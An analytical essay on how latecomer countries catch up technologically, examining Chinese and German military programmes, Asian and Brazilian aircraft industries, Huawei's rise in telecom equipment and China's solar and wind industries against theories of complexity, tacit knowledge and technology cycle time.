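The economist Alexander Gerschenkron's "advantage of backwardness" is the idea that latecomers can catch up quickly by using research that the leaders have already paid for. This advantage requires that the leaders' knowledge spreads and that a latecomer can easily acquire the means to use it. Gilli and Gilli challenged this idea in *International Security*, arguing that the growing complexity of weapons has undermined both conditions.

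In the early twentieth century, a country could use much the same machine tools and skills to make bicycles, cars and weapons. Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, require much more specialized equipment and skills. Three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make one easier to detect.

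The knowledge also spreads less easily. Engineers choose between designs through trial and error and judgement, and often cannot explain afterwards why one worked better. No one person knows more than a small part of the whole. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, an American stealth fighter, so a defector could take only a fraction of the necessary knowledge abroad.

Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. The United States repeatedly failed to remake Fogbank, a material for nuclear warheads that it had produced in the 1980s. Few records of the process survived, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Remaking it took ten years and more than $90 million, according to Gilli and Gilli. The case shows the harm of not writing knowledge down, but because the records were so poor, it does not show that the knowledge was impossible to write down.

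### Germany's battleships and China's stealth fighter

Gilli and Gilli tested their argument by comparing two rising powers that tried to match the leading power's best weapon. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with the firepower of two or three older ones. Germany had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876, and its navy had blocked research on turbines, which gave the *Dreadnought* its speed. Germany still matched the new type within three to five years.

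German industry made this possible. The steelmaker Krupp produced six-inch armour about as effective as eight-inch British plate, and the chemical industry supplied better propellants for shells. According to Gilli and Gilli, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and appeared to have much better access to American technology. Chinese hackers took some 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters, from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011. China also obtained an American stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. The J-20 entered service in 2017, but Gilli and Gilli judged it clearly inferior to the American F-22. The J-20 was easier to detect from the sides and rear, its engines were too weak, and it had problems with its flight control software.

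The few years for Germany and the two decades for China are measured from different starting points. The German period begins when the *Dreadnought* entered service, while the Chinese period begins when China started its own programme. Measured from the F-22's entry into service in 2005, the J-20 came 12 years later. The F-22 itself took about 20 years to develop, so China took about as long as the United States. Complexity puts a latecomer further behind only if it slows the latecomer more than the leader. The similar development times are good evidence that imitation saved China little time, but not that China was slower.

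Germany also started with some of the world's best steel and chemical firms, whereas the only combat aircraft China had made were Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Gilli and Gilli would answer that Germany could use its civilian industries only because battleships were simple enough. That is plausible, but China started so much further from the frontier that it might have taken longer even if combat aircraft had been no more complex than battleships.

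The stolen designs are a weaker test of tacit knowledge than they seem. China was already testing a J-20 in 2010, so some of the data came too late to influence the basic design. Gilli and Gilli also lacked good evidence about the aircraft's electronics. They inferred, partly from China's trouble with engines and with easier software, that the electronics were poor, which assumes some of what they wanted to show.

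Their evidence on cost has problems too. They put the J-20's cost advantage over the F-22 at only 14–20%, but the prices they cite, $100–120 million against $143 million, imply 16–30%. They also note that restarting F-22 production only six years after it stopped would have cost the United States $10 billion. But a restart involves replacing tools and suppliers, so that figure doesn't isolate the cost of lost know-how.

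The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China was second only to the United States in stealth. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that second place may count for little in combat, because a tiny defect can let an enemy's radar find the aircraft. They added that stealth had spread slowly, although a Soviet physicist had published the scientific explanation in 1962. But their first point is about combat, and second place in the world is still impressive technological catch-up for a country that had so recently been making old Soviet designs.

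China has also made considerable progress since then. According to *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, by the London defence think tank RUSI, China had around 50 J-20s in 2020 and was building about 20 a year. By late 2025, it was building about 120 a year of an improved version that RUSI considers technologically mature.

RUSI does not compare this version directly with the F-22. A sceptical opinion article in Asia Times, *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025), argued that the J-20 may be as visible to radar as the Super Hornet, an older American fighter without full stealth. Outsiders cannot settle the question from public information. In any case, Gilli and Gilli predicted only that China could not catch up in a fraction of the leaders' time and at a fraction of their cost, not that it would fail.

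China has done better in air-to-air missiles, and RUSI reports that at least two of its types outrange their American and European equivalents. This fits the argument about complexity fairly well, since missiles are much smaller systems than fighters and are made in much larger numbers.

### Learning through joint projects

If tacit knowledge passes mainly between people who work together, joint projects should teach latecomers things that documents can't. Lee and Yoon (2015), in *A comparative study of technological learning and organizational capability development in complex products systems*, examined this in the military aircraft industries of South Korea, Brazil and China. (This Lee is Joosung Lee, not Keun Lee.)

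South Korea started with maintenance and then assembled American fighters under licence, which taught it manufacturing but little about design. For its T-50 supersonic trainer, it used offsets, benefits that a foreign arms seller provides in return for an order. It sent 24 engineers to the British company BAe for 14 months, then designed the aircraft with America's Lockheed Martin, with joint reviews every three months. The T-50 first flew in 2002, and Indonesia ordered 16 in 2011.

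Brazil started with research instead. It set up an aerospace research centre in 1945 and an engineering school in 1950, and the aircraft maker Embraer grew out of them in 1969. In the 1980s Embraer took a 30% share in the AMX, a ground-attack jet, alongside two Italian companies. There it learned computer-aided design, electronic flight control and how to manage a network of suppliers. The AMX sold poorly abroad, but Embraer used the experience in its later airliners.

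China had fewer willing partners. The Soviet Union helped it build fighters under licence in the 1950s, but withdrew its advisers after the two governments fell out. China then relied on reverse engineering, which means taking a product apart to work out how to make it. Israel and Russia later helped, including with kits and manufacturing documents for a Russian fighter in the 1990s.

All three countries learned systems integration last, after making parts and assembling aircraft, as the complexity argument implies. The evidence that joint projects work better than reverse engineering is less clear. China ended up with more advanced fighters than the other two, but it had a much larger military programme.

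Lee and Yoon interviewed senior engineers from the T-50 programme and Embraer, who had reason to judge their own projects favourably, but nobody from the Chinese programme. They measured learning partly by counting patents, which mostly reflect codified knowledge. Lockheed Martin did half the work on the T-50, including the flight controls and electronics, which are among the hardest parts to learn.

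A latecomer can also gain a great deal of know-how from joint work with a partner and still not become competitive. Japan had collaborated with the United States on weapons for decades before it developed the F-2 fighter from the American F-16. Gilli and Gilli cite an assessment that the F-2 was no better than the F-16 and cost at least twice as much to produce.

### Three properties that can come apart

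Slow obsolescence, complexity and tacitness can each occur without the others, but writers on catch-up often treat them as a single property, perhaps because jet engines seem to have all three. Complexity does tend to make knowledge more tacit, because engineers have to learn more by trial when a product's parts interact in more ways.

Clothing has a long technology cycle but is not a complex product system, and latecomers have entered the industry easily. Mobile networks are complex, but much of the knowledge behind them quickly becomes outdated. The *Dreadnought* was expensive, engineering-intensive and one of a small number, so it meets Hobday's definition of a complex product system. Germany still matched it quickly, which suggests that much of the necessary knowledge was easy to transfer or work out. Fogbank is a single material rather than a system of many parts, but its makers' experience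 was very hard to replace.

The properties also predict different obstacles for a latecomer, and different remedies.

| Property | What a latecomer should experience | What should help most |
|---|---|---|
| Slow obsolescence | Old patents and old knowledge still stand in its way | Licences, time to study, or a new branch of the field |
| Complexity | It makes good parts before it can make a good whole, and faults appear late | Repeated projects, thorough testing and a patient first buyer |
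| Tacitness | It obtains the documents and still cannot make the product | Experienced staff, joint work and its own practice |

The distinction between slow obsolescence and tacitness matters most for Keun Lee's theory, because patents record little tacit knowledge. Engineers in a field might cite only patents from the last five years while relying on skills their firms have built up over forty years. The field would look short-cycle in the patent record but be very hard to enter.

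Some failures have nothing to do with any of the three. A spy ring gave the Soviet Union information about making the US Navy's quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet factories lacked milling machines accurate enough to produce them. A propeller is not a complex system, and there is no sign that the Soviet engineers failed to understand the information. A latecomer can sometimes buy the machines it lacks.

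## Telecom equipment: rapid generations and a neglected rural market

Telecom equipment has short technology cycles and China leads the world in it, as Lee's theory predicts. But Huawei first succeeded by selling fairly old technology in rural areas that its foreign rivals had neglected, not by leapfrogging. New generations of mobile technology helped it overtake those rivals only later, after it had learned a good deal from the older technology.

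### What each generation made obsolete

A telephone switch connects one line to another. Older switches did this with moving metal contacts, and making them took great skill in precision mechanics. Digital switches convert speech into numbers and use a computer program to route calls, so experience with mechanical parts lost much of its value, and software and chip design became more important.

Mobile networks have moved to a new generation about once a decade. First-generation networks gave each caller a separate radio frequency (Li, Capone and Malerba, 2019, *The long march to catch-up*). GSM, the European second-generation (2G) standard, let callers share a frequency by taking turns in tiny time slots. Third-generation (3G) standards separated callers by codes, and 4G changed the radio method again and carried all traffic as internet data. Each change affected the phones, the radio equipment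 and the network behind it, so every supplier had to develop new products.

New generations did not always hurt the established firms, however. Ericsson launched its AXE switch in 1977, and its modular design made it easy to adapt to several first-generation mobile standards. By 1989 Ericsson had 40% of the world market for mobile telephone systems, according to *Catch-up Strategy of an Emerging Firm in an Emerging Country* (Joo, Oh and Lee, 2016). Huawei's first digital switch came 16 years after the AXE, much too late to catch the leaders unprepared for digital switching.

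Mu and Lee (2005) argued in *Knowledge diffusion, market segmentation and technological catch-up* that digital switches developed along a fairly predictable path, so a Chinese firm entering late could tell what it would need to build next.

### How the knowledge reached Huawei

*China's Development Model* (Liu 2005) reported that China bought switches from so many foreign suppliers in the 1980s that its network used eight standards from seven countries. Under a policy of "trading market for technology", the government gave foreign firms access to Chinese customers in return for sharing their knowledge. Mu and Lee traced how knowledge of digital switching spread from Shanghai Bell, the first joint venture with a foreign switch maker, to a consortium of Chinese researchers and then to local firms, including Huawei.

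Some of this knowledge spread when Huawei hired engineers who had worked on the HJD-04, a Chinese digital switch, at the state-owned company Great Dragon. One would expect tacit knowledge to spread this way, though the engineers' experience was with a Chinese product and not directly with a foreign one.

Importing equipment taught Chinese firms much less. According to Liu, they typically spent about $5 on mastering the technology for every $100 they spent on foreign equipment, so they fell behind again and had to import the next generation too. *Patterns of technological learning and catch-up strategies in latecomer firms* (Shan and Jolly, 2011) reports four case studies in which the leading Chinese telecom firms relied mainly on their own research and development, with some help from alliances.

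Huawei began in 1987 as a reseller of switches from Hong Kong. In 1990 it decided to make its own. After repeated failures, its five researchers developed their first switch in 1991 by taking apart imported equipment. It was analogue and could serve 512 lines. Huawei followed it in 1993 with a digital switch for 2,000 lines, which it had expanded to 10,000 by 1995. In 1998 Huawei became China's largest supplier of digital switches.

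### A protected start in the countryside

Huawei sold its early switches in rural areas and small cities. Mu and Lee argued that foreign companies had little reason to compete there because profit margins were low. Foreign companies also had plenty of business in the larger cities and knew rural customers less well than local firms did.

A latecomer with older technology usually needs a market like this. *Economics of Technological Leapfrogging* (Lee, 2019) points out that such a firm cannot compete for the leaders' customers because its products are less productive, so it has to look for buyers at the cheaper end. *Path-following or Leapfrogging in Catching-up* (Liu and Dalum, 2008) gives the mismatch between foreign products and Chinese needs as a primary reason local firms innovated at all. A foreign switch might work well but cost too much for a small town, or need conditions the town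 could not provide.

The government partly created the rural market. A five-year plan in the late 1990s to bring telephones to every village kept up demand for small, cheap switches. The government also taxed imported equipment, encouraged operators to buy Chinese products and arranged loans for Huawei. But other Chinese firms had similar support, and even ZTE, the second largest, remained well behind Huawei.

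Huawei tried the same approach with mobile networks. In 1998 it installed its first GSM network in Inner Mongolia, a remote region, and later designed equipment that covered large areas and was easy to install in difficult places. This time the foreign companies were better prepared. They cut prices and defended the profitable city market, and in the early 2000s four of them still accounted for about 90% of GSM network equipment sales in China.

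The Chinese firms therefore looked for similar customers abroad. Huawei entered Russia in 1996, Latin America in 1997 and Africa in 1998, and many of the technical problems there resembled those of rural China. In 2007 Huawei and ZTE together had only 13% of China's GSM market, compared with Ericsson's 42%. Two years later they had 53% of China's market for 3G network equipment.

The jump from 13% to 53% is the best evidence in this case that a new generation opened a window of opportunity. But 2009 was also when the government issued 3G licences, and state-owned operators bought the equipment, so the Chinese firms may have won some of these orders for political reasons.

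Huawei's December 2004 contract in the Netherlands is better evidence that its technology had caught up. Huawei beat Ericsson to supply a 3G network to the operator Telfort, which had no obvious reason to favour a Chinese firm. Huawei had split the base station, the equipment that exchanges radio signals with phones, into smaller units. Telfort could add these to its existing sites instead of building new sites, which cut the cost of owning the network by a third.

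Huawei also benefited from a severe downturn that had little to do with how quickly patents went out of date. Telecom investment in rich countries fell from $241 billion in 2000 to $150 billion in 2002, after the internet boom collapsed. Operators became more careful about costs just as Huawei was trying to enter Europe. Ericsson, Canada's Nortel and America's Lucent each lost more than half of their equipment sales between 2000 and 2002. Lucent later merged with the French company Alcatel, and Nortel filed for bankruptcy protection in 2009.

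### Huawei and Ericsson in the patent record

Joo and colleagues used patents to test whether Huawei had caught up by imitating Ericsson or by developing different technology. They analysed applications that the two firms filed at the European Patent Office between 2000 and 2010. They chose European patents because Chinese ones would have favoured Huawei, and American ones would have understated its strength, as it sold little in North America.

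Huawei and Ericsson worked on very similar subjects. They scored 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that two firms divide their patents among technical fields in the same proportions. But they rarely cited the same earlier patents. On a separate index of this overlap, they scored 0.045, compared with 0.39 for the South Korean company Samsung and its Japanese rival Sony. Huawei's patents also cited Ericsson's less and less. Joo and colleagues concluded that Huawei had started by imitating Ericsson and then taken its own path.

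Lee (2024) reports in *Coevolution of Firms with Sectoral, Regional, and National Systems* that Huawei filed more patents than Ericsson from 2007, matched its self-citation rate (the share of citations that go to a firm's own patents) in 2008 and overtook it in revenue in 2012. Huawei's patents had a shorter cycle time than Ericsson's from the beginning.

The 2007 date is for American patents. Huawei passed Ericsson in yearly filings at the Chinese patent office in 2001 and at the European one in 2008. The European data are unusable after 2008. They show Huawei's applications falling from 627 that year to 90 in 2009 and 3 in 2010, almost certainly because the database did not yet include the most recent ones.

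A firm can increase its patent count by filing on minor inventions, so Joo and colleagues compared how often later patents cited each firm's patents. Huawei's received more citations on average from the start, but it filed only three European applications in 2000 and 28 in 2001, probably for its best inventions, while Ericsson filed for most of its inventions. The comparison is fairer from the middle of the decade, when the two firms filed similar numbers of applications and Huawei still led. Yet Ericsson hardly ever cited Huawei's patents, which is odd if they were so valuable, since both firms worked on the same subjects.

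A rising rate of self-citation suggests that a firm is building on its own inventions, but part of the rise is automatic, as it is for countries. If most of a young firm's patents are recent, its self-citations must be recent too. Huawei's shorter cycle time may therefore partly reflect its youth rather than a deliberate choice of newer technology.

The cycle-time result also provides little support for Lee's main claim, because the claim is about differences between industries and Huawei and Ericsson were in the same industry. Differences between their patents may help show how Huawei competed, but testing the claim requires a comparison with industries where knowledge becomes outdated more slowly.

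Comparing total revenue overstates Huawei's position in network equipment because its sales included phones, which made up 22% of the total in 2012. Ericsson had moved its phone business into a joint venture with Sony in 2001. In 2013 Huawei's revenue was $39.4 billion and Ericsson's was $35.4 billion. If phones were still 22% of Huawei's revenue, the rest was only about $30.7 billion, so Huawei probably overtook Ericsson in network equipment later than 2012, the date usually given. Its lead is no longer in doubt, since its 31% share of world telecom equipment revenue in the first half of 2025 did not include phones.

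Joo and colleagues also inferred that technological catch-up comes before market catch-up, because Huawei passed Ericsson in patents before it did in revenue. That may be true of the world market, but in China Huawei was already the largest supplier of digital switches in 1998, three years before it passed Ericsson in Chinese patent filings. Its sales there paid for much of the research that later produced the patents.

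### What happens without the rural market

Li and colleagues used a computer simulation to explore how China's telecom equipment industry might have developed with a smaller rural market. The simulation covered 1998 to 2016, including the arrival of 3G and 4G, and began with ten weak Chinese firms and eight strong foreign ones. City customers cared more about quality, while rural customers cared more about price. Firms spent their profits on research.

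Old skills carried over to the new generation to a degree set by a number, *θ*. A firm's research on a new generation produced results around an average of

*θ* × (its ability in the previous generation) + (1 − *θ*) × (its ability in the new one).

If *θ* is zero, experience with 2G is worthless for developing 3G. Li and colleagues ran each version 1,000 times and averaged the results.

| Rural market | Carry-over of skills | What happened to the Chinese firms |
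|---|---|---|
| Large | Moderate, to match the real history | They gained more of the city market with each generation |
| Small | Any level tested | They failed to catch up, and most of the original firms soon went out of business |
| Large | One-twentieth of the historical setting | They won only a small share of the city market |
| Large | None | They never entered 3G or 4G |
| Large | Twenty times the historical setting | They caught up, but higher carry-over gave them no further advantage over foreign firms |

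These results complicate the idea that latecomers benefit when knowledge becomes obsolete, because the Chinese firms did best when new generations of equipment gave them an opening but left their own experience useful. A generation that made all experience worthless would hurt the leaders, but the latecomers would also lose the benefit of what they had learned in the countryside. Both groups would have to start again, and the leaders would have more money for research.

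Huawei's own figures fit this gradual pattern. It claimed to hold about 2% of the essential patents for the 2G standard GSM, 6% for the main European 3G standard and 15% for 4G. A patent is essential if nobody can make a product that meets the standard without using the invention.

However, part of the simulation's result is built into its assumptions. A firm's chance of entering a new generation is proportional to *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is its ability in the old one. The chance is highest at *r* = 0.5, and a firm at 0.9 is only 36% as likely to enter as one at 0.5, so the formula itself makes the strongest firms hesitate. Such hesitation is plausible, but Ericsson was not so slow. In 2009, Ericsson and Huawei built the world's first 4G networks, both for the Nordic operator TeliaSonera.

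### A complex product that a beginner could build small

Complexity alone did not prevent catch-up in telephone switches, which researchers have long classed as complex product systems. Seven years after its first switch, Huawei had the largest share of China's digital switch supply.

Telephone switches can be small, so Huawei could build one for 512 lines, learn from its faults, and then try 2,000 and 10,000 lines. China had thousands of small towns, so the company could sell many similar switches without waiting years for each order. If one failed, a few hundred households temporarily lost telephone service. Jet engine makers have no similar market to start in, because an engine failure endangers passengers even on a small airliner.

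Modular design makes a complex product easier to learn. A firm can improve one module without changing the others, or buy the modules it cannot yet make, as Chinese telecom firms did with foreign chips. Liu argued that Chinese firms in several industries caught up by combining purchased technology with close knowledge of local customers, and developed their own technology only later. Software also helps, because engineers can fix a fault in one switch and copy the fix to all the others. Published standards codify much of the knowledge by describing how the parts of a network must work together.

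Modularity and software probably explain better than cycle time why Huawei could master such a complex product. But every latecomer had access to modularity, software and short technology cycles, so none of these explains why Huawei in particular succeeded. *Explaining Divergent Stories of Catch-up in the Telecommunication Equipment Industry* (Lee, Mani and Mu, 2012) compares Brazil, China, India and South Korea, which had different results in the same industry. India also had a very large rural population, so a rural market cannot be sufficient either.

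South Korea and China also succeeded in different industries. Lee's earlier work attributed South Korea's success in memory chips and cars to predictable innovation, and its weaker results in personal computers and consumer electronics to unpredictable innovation. Liu and Dalum pointed out that the pattern in China was roughly the opposite, and warned against explaining catch-up by a technology's features without considering what local customers needed.

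The segmented market explains the order of Huawei's successes well, and cycle time does not explain it at all. Huawei moved from villages to small cities to large ones, then to poorer countries and finally to Western Europe, and it repeated part of this route when it entered the mobile business. Chinese firms also had two chances in quick succession, with 2G and 3G. They won little of China's urban market with 2G but more than half of Chinese network sales with 3G, although knowledge became outdated quickly in both periods.

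Rapid change may still have been necessary for Huawei to become the world leader. Without new generations of network technology, it might have remained a successful supplier of cheap equipment while Ericsson kept the best customers. The Dutch contract came when European operators were replacing 2G with 3G and had to buy new equipment anyway. If they had kept their existing networks, Huawei would have had far fewer chances to show them what it could do.

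## Solar panels: purchasable equipment and fast learning in production

Unlike Huawei, which began with domestic customers its foreign rivals had neglected, Chinese solar companies sold almost everything abroad, yet they became the world's largest producers within about six years. A standard product, machines that anyone could buy and heavily subsidized demand may explain this rise better than Lee's theory does. The rise seems to fit the theory, but the basic design of the solar cell was already decades old, so knowledge in the field may not have been going out of date especially fast.

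### How factories make a panel

Most solar panels contain crystalline silicon. A chemical plant first turns crude silicon into a gas, distils the gas to remove impurities, and deposits very pure silicon, called polysilicon, onto hot rods. A furnace melts the polysilicon and lets it solidify into a large block or crystal called an ingot. Wire saws slice the ingot into thin wafers. A cell factory treats each wafer so that light drives an electric current through it, then prints metal contacts on the surface. The last step is to wire the cells together and seal them behind glass to make a panel, which the industry calls a module.

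A newcomer could skip the early steps by buying finished cells and assembling them into modules, or by buying wafers and a cell production line. *Technology Life-Cycles in the Energy Sector* (Huenteler, Schmidt et al., 2016) describes these lines as large, specialized and automated, processing cells in batches of several thousand. Equipment makers had already worked out much of the process and built it into the machines they sold. *Catch-up dynamics in early industry lifecycle stages* (Binz, Gosens et al., 2020) found that China's first solar companies depended almost completely on imported equipment.

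Some know-how still had to come through people. Entrepreneurs returning from abroad brought the technology to China. *A dynamic multi-sector analysis of technological catch-up* (Rosiello and Maleki, 2021) attributes the transfer of tacit knowledge to experienced staff who moved and to direct work with foreign partners.

Buying equipment alone was not enough for China to catch up. A state-owned factory in Yunnan bought a complete American production line for solar cells in 1984 and became the country's largest cell maker, but China's share of the world market was still close to zero in 2001.

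Polysilicon was harder to enter than cells or modules. Plants are expensive and use a lot of electricity, and slight contamination can ruin a whole batch. The leading American, German and Japanese producers had learned to run such plants while supplying the chip industry. Chinese firms became the largest polysilicon producers years after they took the lead in cells and modules. Meanwhile, some Western companies they drove out of panel making moved into silicon and production equipment.

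The country, the government and the final customers were the same for every step, so this delay suggests that access to process know-how mattered, although the cost of the plants may also have held Chinese firms back. It is weak evidence about cycle time, which would have to be measured separately for polysilicon.

### European subsidies, a slump and a home market

The title of *Green windows of opportunity* (Lema, Fu and Rabellotti, 2020) refers to the temporary, favourable conditions that the shift to cleaner technology creates for latecomers. Changes in technology, demand or policy can contribute to these conditions, but governments usually start the process because private demand alone tends to be too small. Cleaner energy benefits everyone, whether or not they pay for it.

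In the mid-1990s, European and Japanese governments created small protected markets for solar power. German, French and Italian companies entered the industry, but Chinese firms missed this early chance because the quality of their products was too low.

A much larger opportunity came around 2001 with Germany's feed-in tariff, which guaranteed producers a high price for solar electricity. According to Binz and colleagues, the tariff created the first mass market for renewable energy. Chinese companies bought production lines, expanded faster than their rivals and exported the panels. *Climate Technology and Development Case* (2018) reports that China overtook Japan as the largest cell producer within six years. In 2011 China made more than 20 gigawatts of modules, 60% of the world total, but installed only about 2 gigawatts at home.

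Sources disagree about how quickly China's share grew. Binz and colleagues put it at more than 60% of panel output by 2007. The Washington think tank ITIF (2020) gives 14% of cell output in 2006 and 60% in 2013. The difference between panels and cells probably doesn't explain such a large gap, and the 2011 figure also suggests the slower rise.

The financial crisis of 2008 then disrupted the foreign markets that Chinese firms depended on. The central government, which had no dedicated programme for the solar industry before the crisis, made solar a strategic industry and supported it with stimulus money and loans from state development banks. Demand moved away from Europe, whose share of the world's new installations fell from 74% in 2011 to 29% in 2013, according to Rosiello and Maleki. The United States imposed duties on Chinese solar products in 2012, and the European Union followed in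 2013.

Several American, European and Japanese manufacturers went bankrupt. The slump could have ruined the Chinese industry too, since it had expanded the most and exported nearly everything. State credit helped it survive, so the downturn was a window of opportunity largely because of policy. China took the lead in the industry even though the main Chinese subsidiary of Suntech, the country's best-known solar company, went bankrupt in 2013.

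Chinese demand replaced much of the lost foreign demand. The government subsidized rooftop panels and paid for demonstration projects under its Golden Sun programme, then supported installation on a much larger scale. IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026) reports that China installed 415 gigawatts in 2025, about 60% of the world's new capacity. PV Tech's *China to add 180-240GW of new solar PV capacity in 2026* (2026) gives the Chinese industry association's figure of 315 gigawatts. The figures differ probably because one counts the panels' rated power and the other counts the power their equipment can feed into the grid. The association expects only 180–240 gigawatts in 2026, so Chinese factories may again need foreign customers more.

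Chinese companies now face little competition from foreign makers of crystalline silicon panels. America's First Solar was the only non-Chinese firm among the 15 largest module suppliers in 2025, according to Enerdata (2026). First Solar's panels use a thin film of another material instead of silicon wafers, and the company has benefited from American subsidies.

Technological catch-up came well after market catch-up. Binz and colleagues found that Chinese firms' own abilities remained limited for a long time and reached the frontier only shortly before 2020. Patents show a similar delay. Rosiello and Maleki counted 1,135 solar inventions by inventors in China between 1980 and 2016, compared with 3,324 in South Korea and 9,071 in Japan.

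By 2022 China accounted for 80% of new solar inventions, according to the European Patent Office's *Inventions for photovoltaics increased more than seventeen-fold in three decades*. That number probably exaggerates its technological lead. Filings in China have grown almost sixfold since 2010, but the number of solar inventions that firms patent internationally has fallen since 2012. Firms have less reason to pay for foreign patents on minor inventions. China's recent efficiency records are stronger evidence that it has reached the frontier.

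### Why fast learning is different from a short cycle

Solar panels have become much cheaper as factories have made more of them. The learning rate is the percentage by which the cost of a product falls each time cumulative output, the total ever produced, doubles. If *L* is the learning rate and *d* the number of doublings,

new cost = old cost × (1 − *L*)^*d*

Analysts usually measure solar learning from prices, because companies rarely publish their costs. The industry's technology roadmap, ITRPV (2026), puts the learning rate at 26% for 1976–2025. If modules cost $1.00 per watt when the world has made 100 gigawatts of them, at this rate they would cost 74 cents at 200 gigawatts, about 55 cents at 400 and 41 cents at 800. After ten doublings of cumulative production, they would cost about 5 cents.

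Prices also depend on shortages, subsidies and competition. Excess factory capacity caused steep price falls in 2023 and 2024, and modules cost about 9 cents per watt at the end of 2025, according to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026). The roadmap's estimate of the learning rate rose from 24.9% two editions earlier to 26%, but some of that increase may reflect companies accepting lower profits or selling at a loss rather than producing more efficiently. The German research institute Fraunhofer ISE gives a similar rate of 26.7% in its *Photovoltaics Report* (2026).

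The learning rate and cycle time measure different things. An industry might cut its unit costs by a quarter with every doubling of cumulative output while its new patents still cited inventions from 30 years ago, or it might replace its technology every few years without lowering its costs.

Fast learning can even protect established firms. If each firm learned only from its own output, a firm that had made eight times as many panels as a latecomer would be three doublings ahead. At a learning rate of 26%, its costs would be 59% lower, and the latecomer might never get started.

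Chinese firms avoided this problem partly because equipment makers sold improved machines to everyone, so a newcomer could buy some of the benefit of other companies' experience. Rapid market growth also made the leaders' past output less important. Suppose a leader has made 10 gigawatts of panels and makes 2 more each year. A newcomer that makes 7 gigawatts a year will match the leader's cumulative output after two years. In a market that had stopped growing, the newcomer would have to take most of those sales from established firms.

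### Was solar a short-cycle technology?

Bell Labs in the United States demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Crystalline silicon has supplied at least 80% of the solar market since 1993, as Huenteler and colleagues showed for the years up to about 2010. A design called TOPCon overtook PERC, the previous leading type, in 2024, according to ITRPV. Both are improved versions of the crystalline silicon cell, so a company that had mastered one did not have to start again with the other.

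Huenteler and colleagues used patent citations to trace how solar and wind inventions built on one another between 1963 and 2009. For each technology, they identified the chain of citations that connected the most important inventions. Of the last 26 patents in the solar chain, from 1987 onwards, 25 were about how to manufacture cells. None of the 36 patents in the wind chain concerned production. Solar followed the usual course of a mass-produced good, in which engineers settle on a design and then concentrate on making it cheaply.

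These results help explain why purchased equipment was so useful, because much of the new knowledge was about processes that a machine could carry out. They do not show how old that knowledge was, because Huenteler and colleagues deliberately excluded citations to patents more than five years older than the citing patent.

Rosiello and Maleki measured cycle time directly, using 414,130 patents in solar power, wind power, and oil and gas production from 1980 to 2016. Solar had the shortest cycle of the three. Its cycle was already short before Chinese producers became important, so their success cannot have caused it. The growth of patenting doesn't explain changes in the cycle very well either. Solar patenting began to grow rapidly around 2000, which should have lowered the average age of cited patents, but the cycle lengthened slightly until the mid-2000s.

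However, wind and oil are a poor standard for judging whether solar's cycle is short. Lee's measure compares a technology with all patents, so solar could have a shorter cycle than wind and still be about average.

Even the difference between solar and wind depends on the measure. Before Huenteler and colleagues removed the older citations, 43% of citations between solar patents had a lag of five years or less, compared with 45% for wind. These percentages give most weight to recent years, when patents were numerous and wind's cycle had become much shorter, so they don't contradict Rosiello and Maleki. *The rise of science in low-carbon energy technologies* (2020) examined citations to scientific papers instead and found almost the same average lag for solar (12.7 years) and wind (12.9 years).

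Rosiello and Maleki also tested whether shorter cycles were associated with catch-up. For each year, they multiplied every country's previous share of patents by the change in its share, then added the results. If a leader with 50% loses two percentage points to a newcomer with 5%, the total is 0.5 × (−0.02) + 0.05 × 0.02, or −0.009. A negative total means that leading countries are losing share.

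Catch-up was more likely when cycles were shorter in solar and in oil and gas, as Lee's theory predicts, but not in wind. Greater complexity was associated with less catch-up in all three industries. Rosiello and Maleki measured complexity by how closely a field's patents linked different classes of technology.

This gives Lee some support, but it is little evidence about China's rise in solar production. South Korea's share of solar patents grew by 10.6 percentage points over the period and China's by only 3.6. The test also had at most 37 yearly observations per industry, and in solar, cycle time was closely correlated with how well inventors could protect their inventions from imitators. Their effects are hard to separate with so few observations.

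Growth in energy consumption had no significant effect on catch-up in any of the industries. This result does not rule out the idea that European demand created a window of opportunity, because the test measured catch-up in patents, whereas European demand mainly helped Chinese companies to sell panels.

Corrocher, Malerba and Morrison (2021), in *Technological regimes, patent growth, and catching-up in green technologies*, found rather different results in American patents filed between 1975 and 2015. Countries' green patenting grew faster in mature technologies and in complex ones. They measured growth among leaders as well as latecomers, so their results do not directly refute Rosiello and Maleki's, but they make it harder to claim that patent studies consistently favour young or simple technologies.

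Standardized mass production therefore explains China's success in solar better than short cycles do. It explains why Chinese firms could buy their production equipment, export easily to buyers they did not know, and cut costs quickly even though the basic design was old. A short cycle may have helped, but it is unclear whether solar had one by Lee's definition.

### Wind turbines

The Chinese government also supported wind power, but turbines are more complex than solar modules. In the mid-2010s a large turbine had several thousand components and could cost $15 million, while a solar module had a few components and cost $150–250. Operation and maintenance made up 20–25% of the cost of wind electricity, but usually less than 5% for solar. Turbine buyers therefore had more reason to care about the manufacturer's record and repair service.

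China's wind industry grew mainly by supplying the home market. A 2005 renewable energy law increased demand, and from 2005 to 2009 the government required 70% of a project's value to come from local suppliers. No Chinese company was among the world's ten largest turbine makers in 2000. By 2018 five were, and together they held more than 30% of the world market, according to *Demand-led catch-up* (Landini, Lema and Malerba, 2020).

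But these companies had sold few turbines abroad, where the established makers had kept most of their customers. The established makers also had a strong patent position. Wind's technology cycle shortened rapidly after 1990, yet the leading countries stopped losing ground in patents in the mid-1990s. Rosiello and Maleki attribute this to the complexity of turbines, since firms in advanced countries controlled the patents and engineering knowledge needed to make the parts work together.

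Chinese turbine manufacturers faced obstacles besides complexity. Chinese policy long rewarded developers for the capacity they installed rather than the electricity it produced, so developers wanted the cheapest turbines. Binz and colleagues argue that meeting this demand made Chinese manufacturers less competitive abroad. Large turbine parts are also expensive to transport, which favours local production everywhere.

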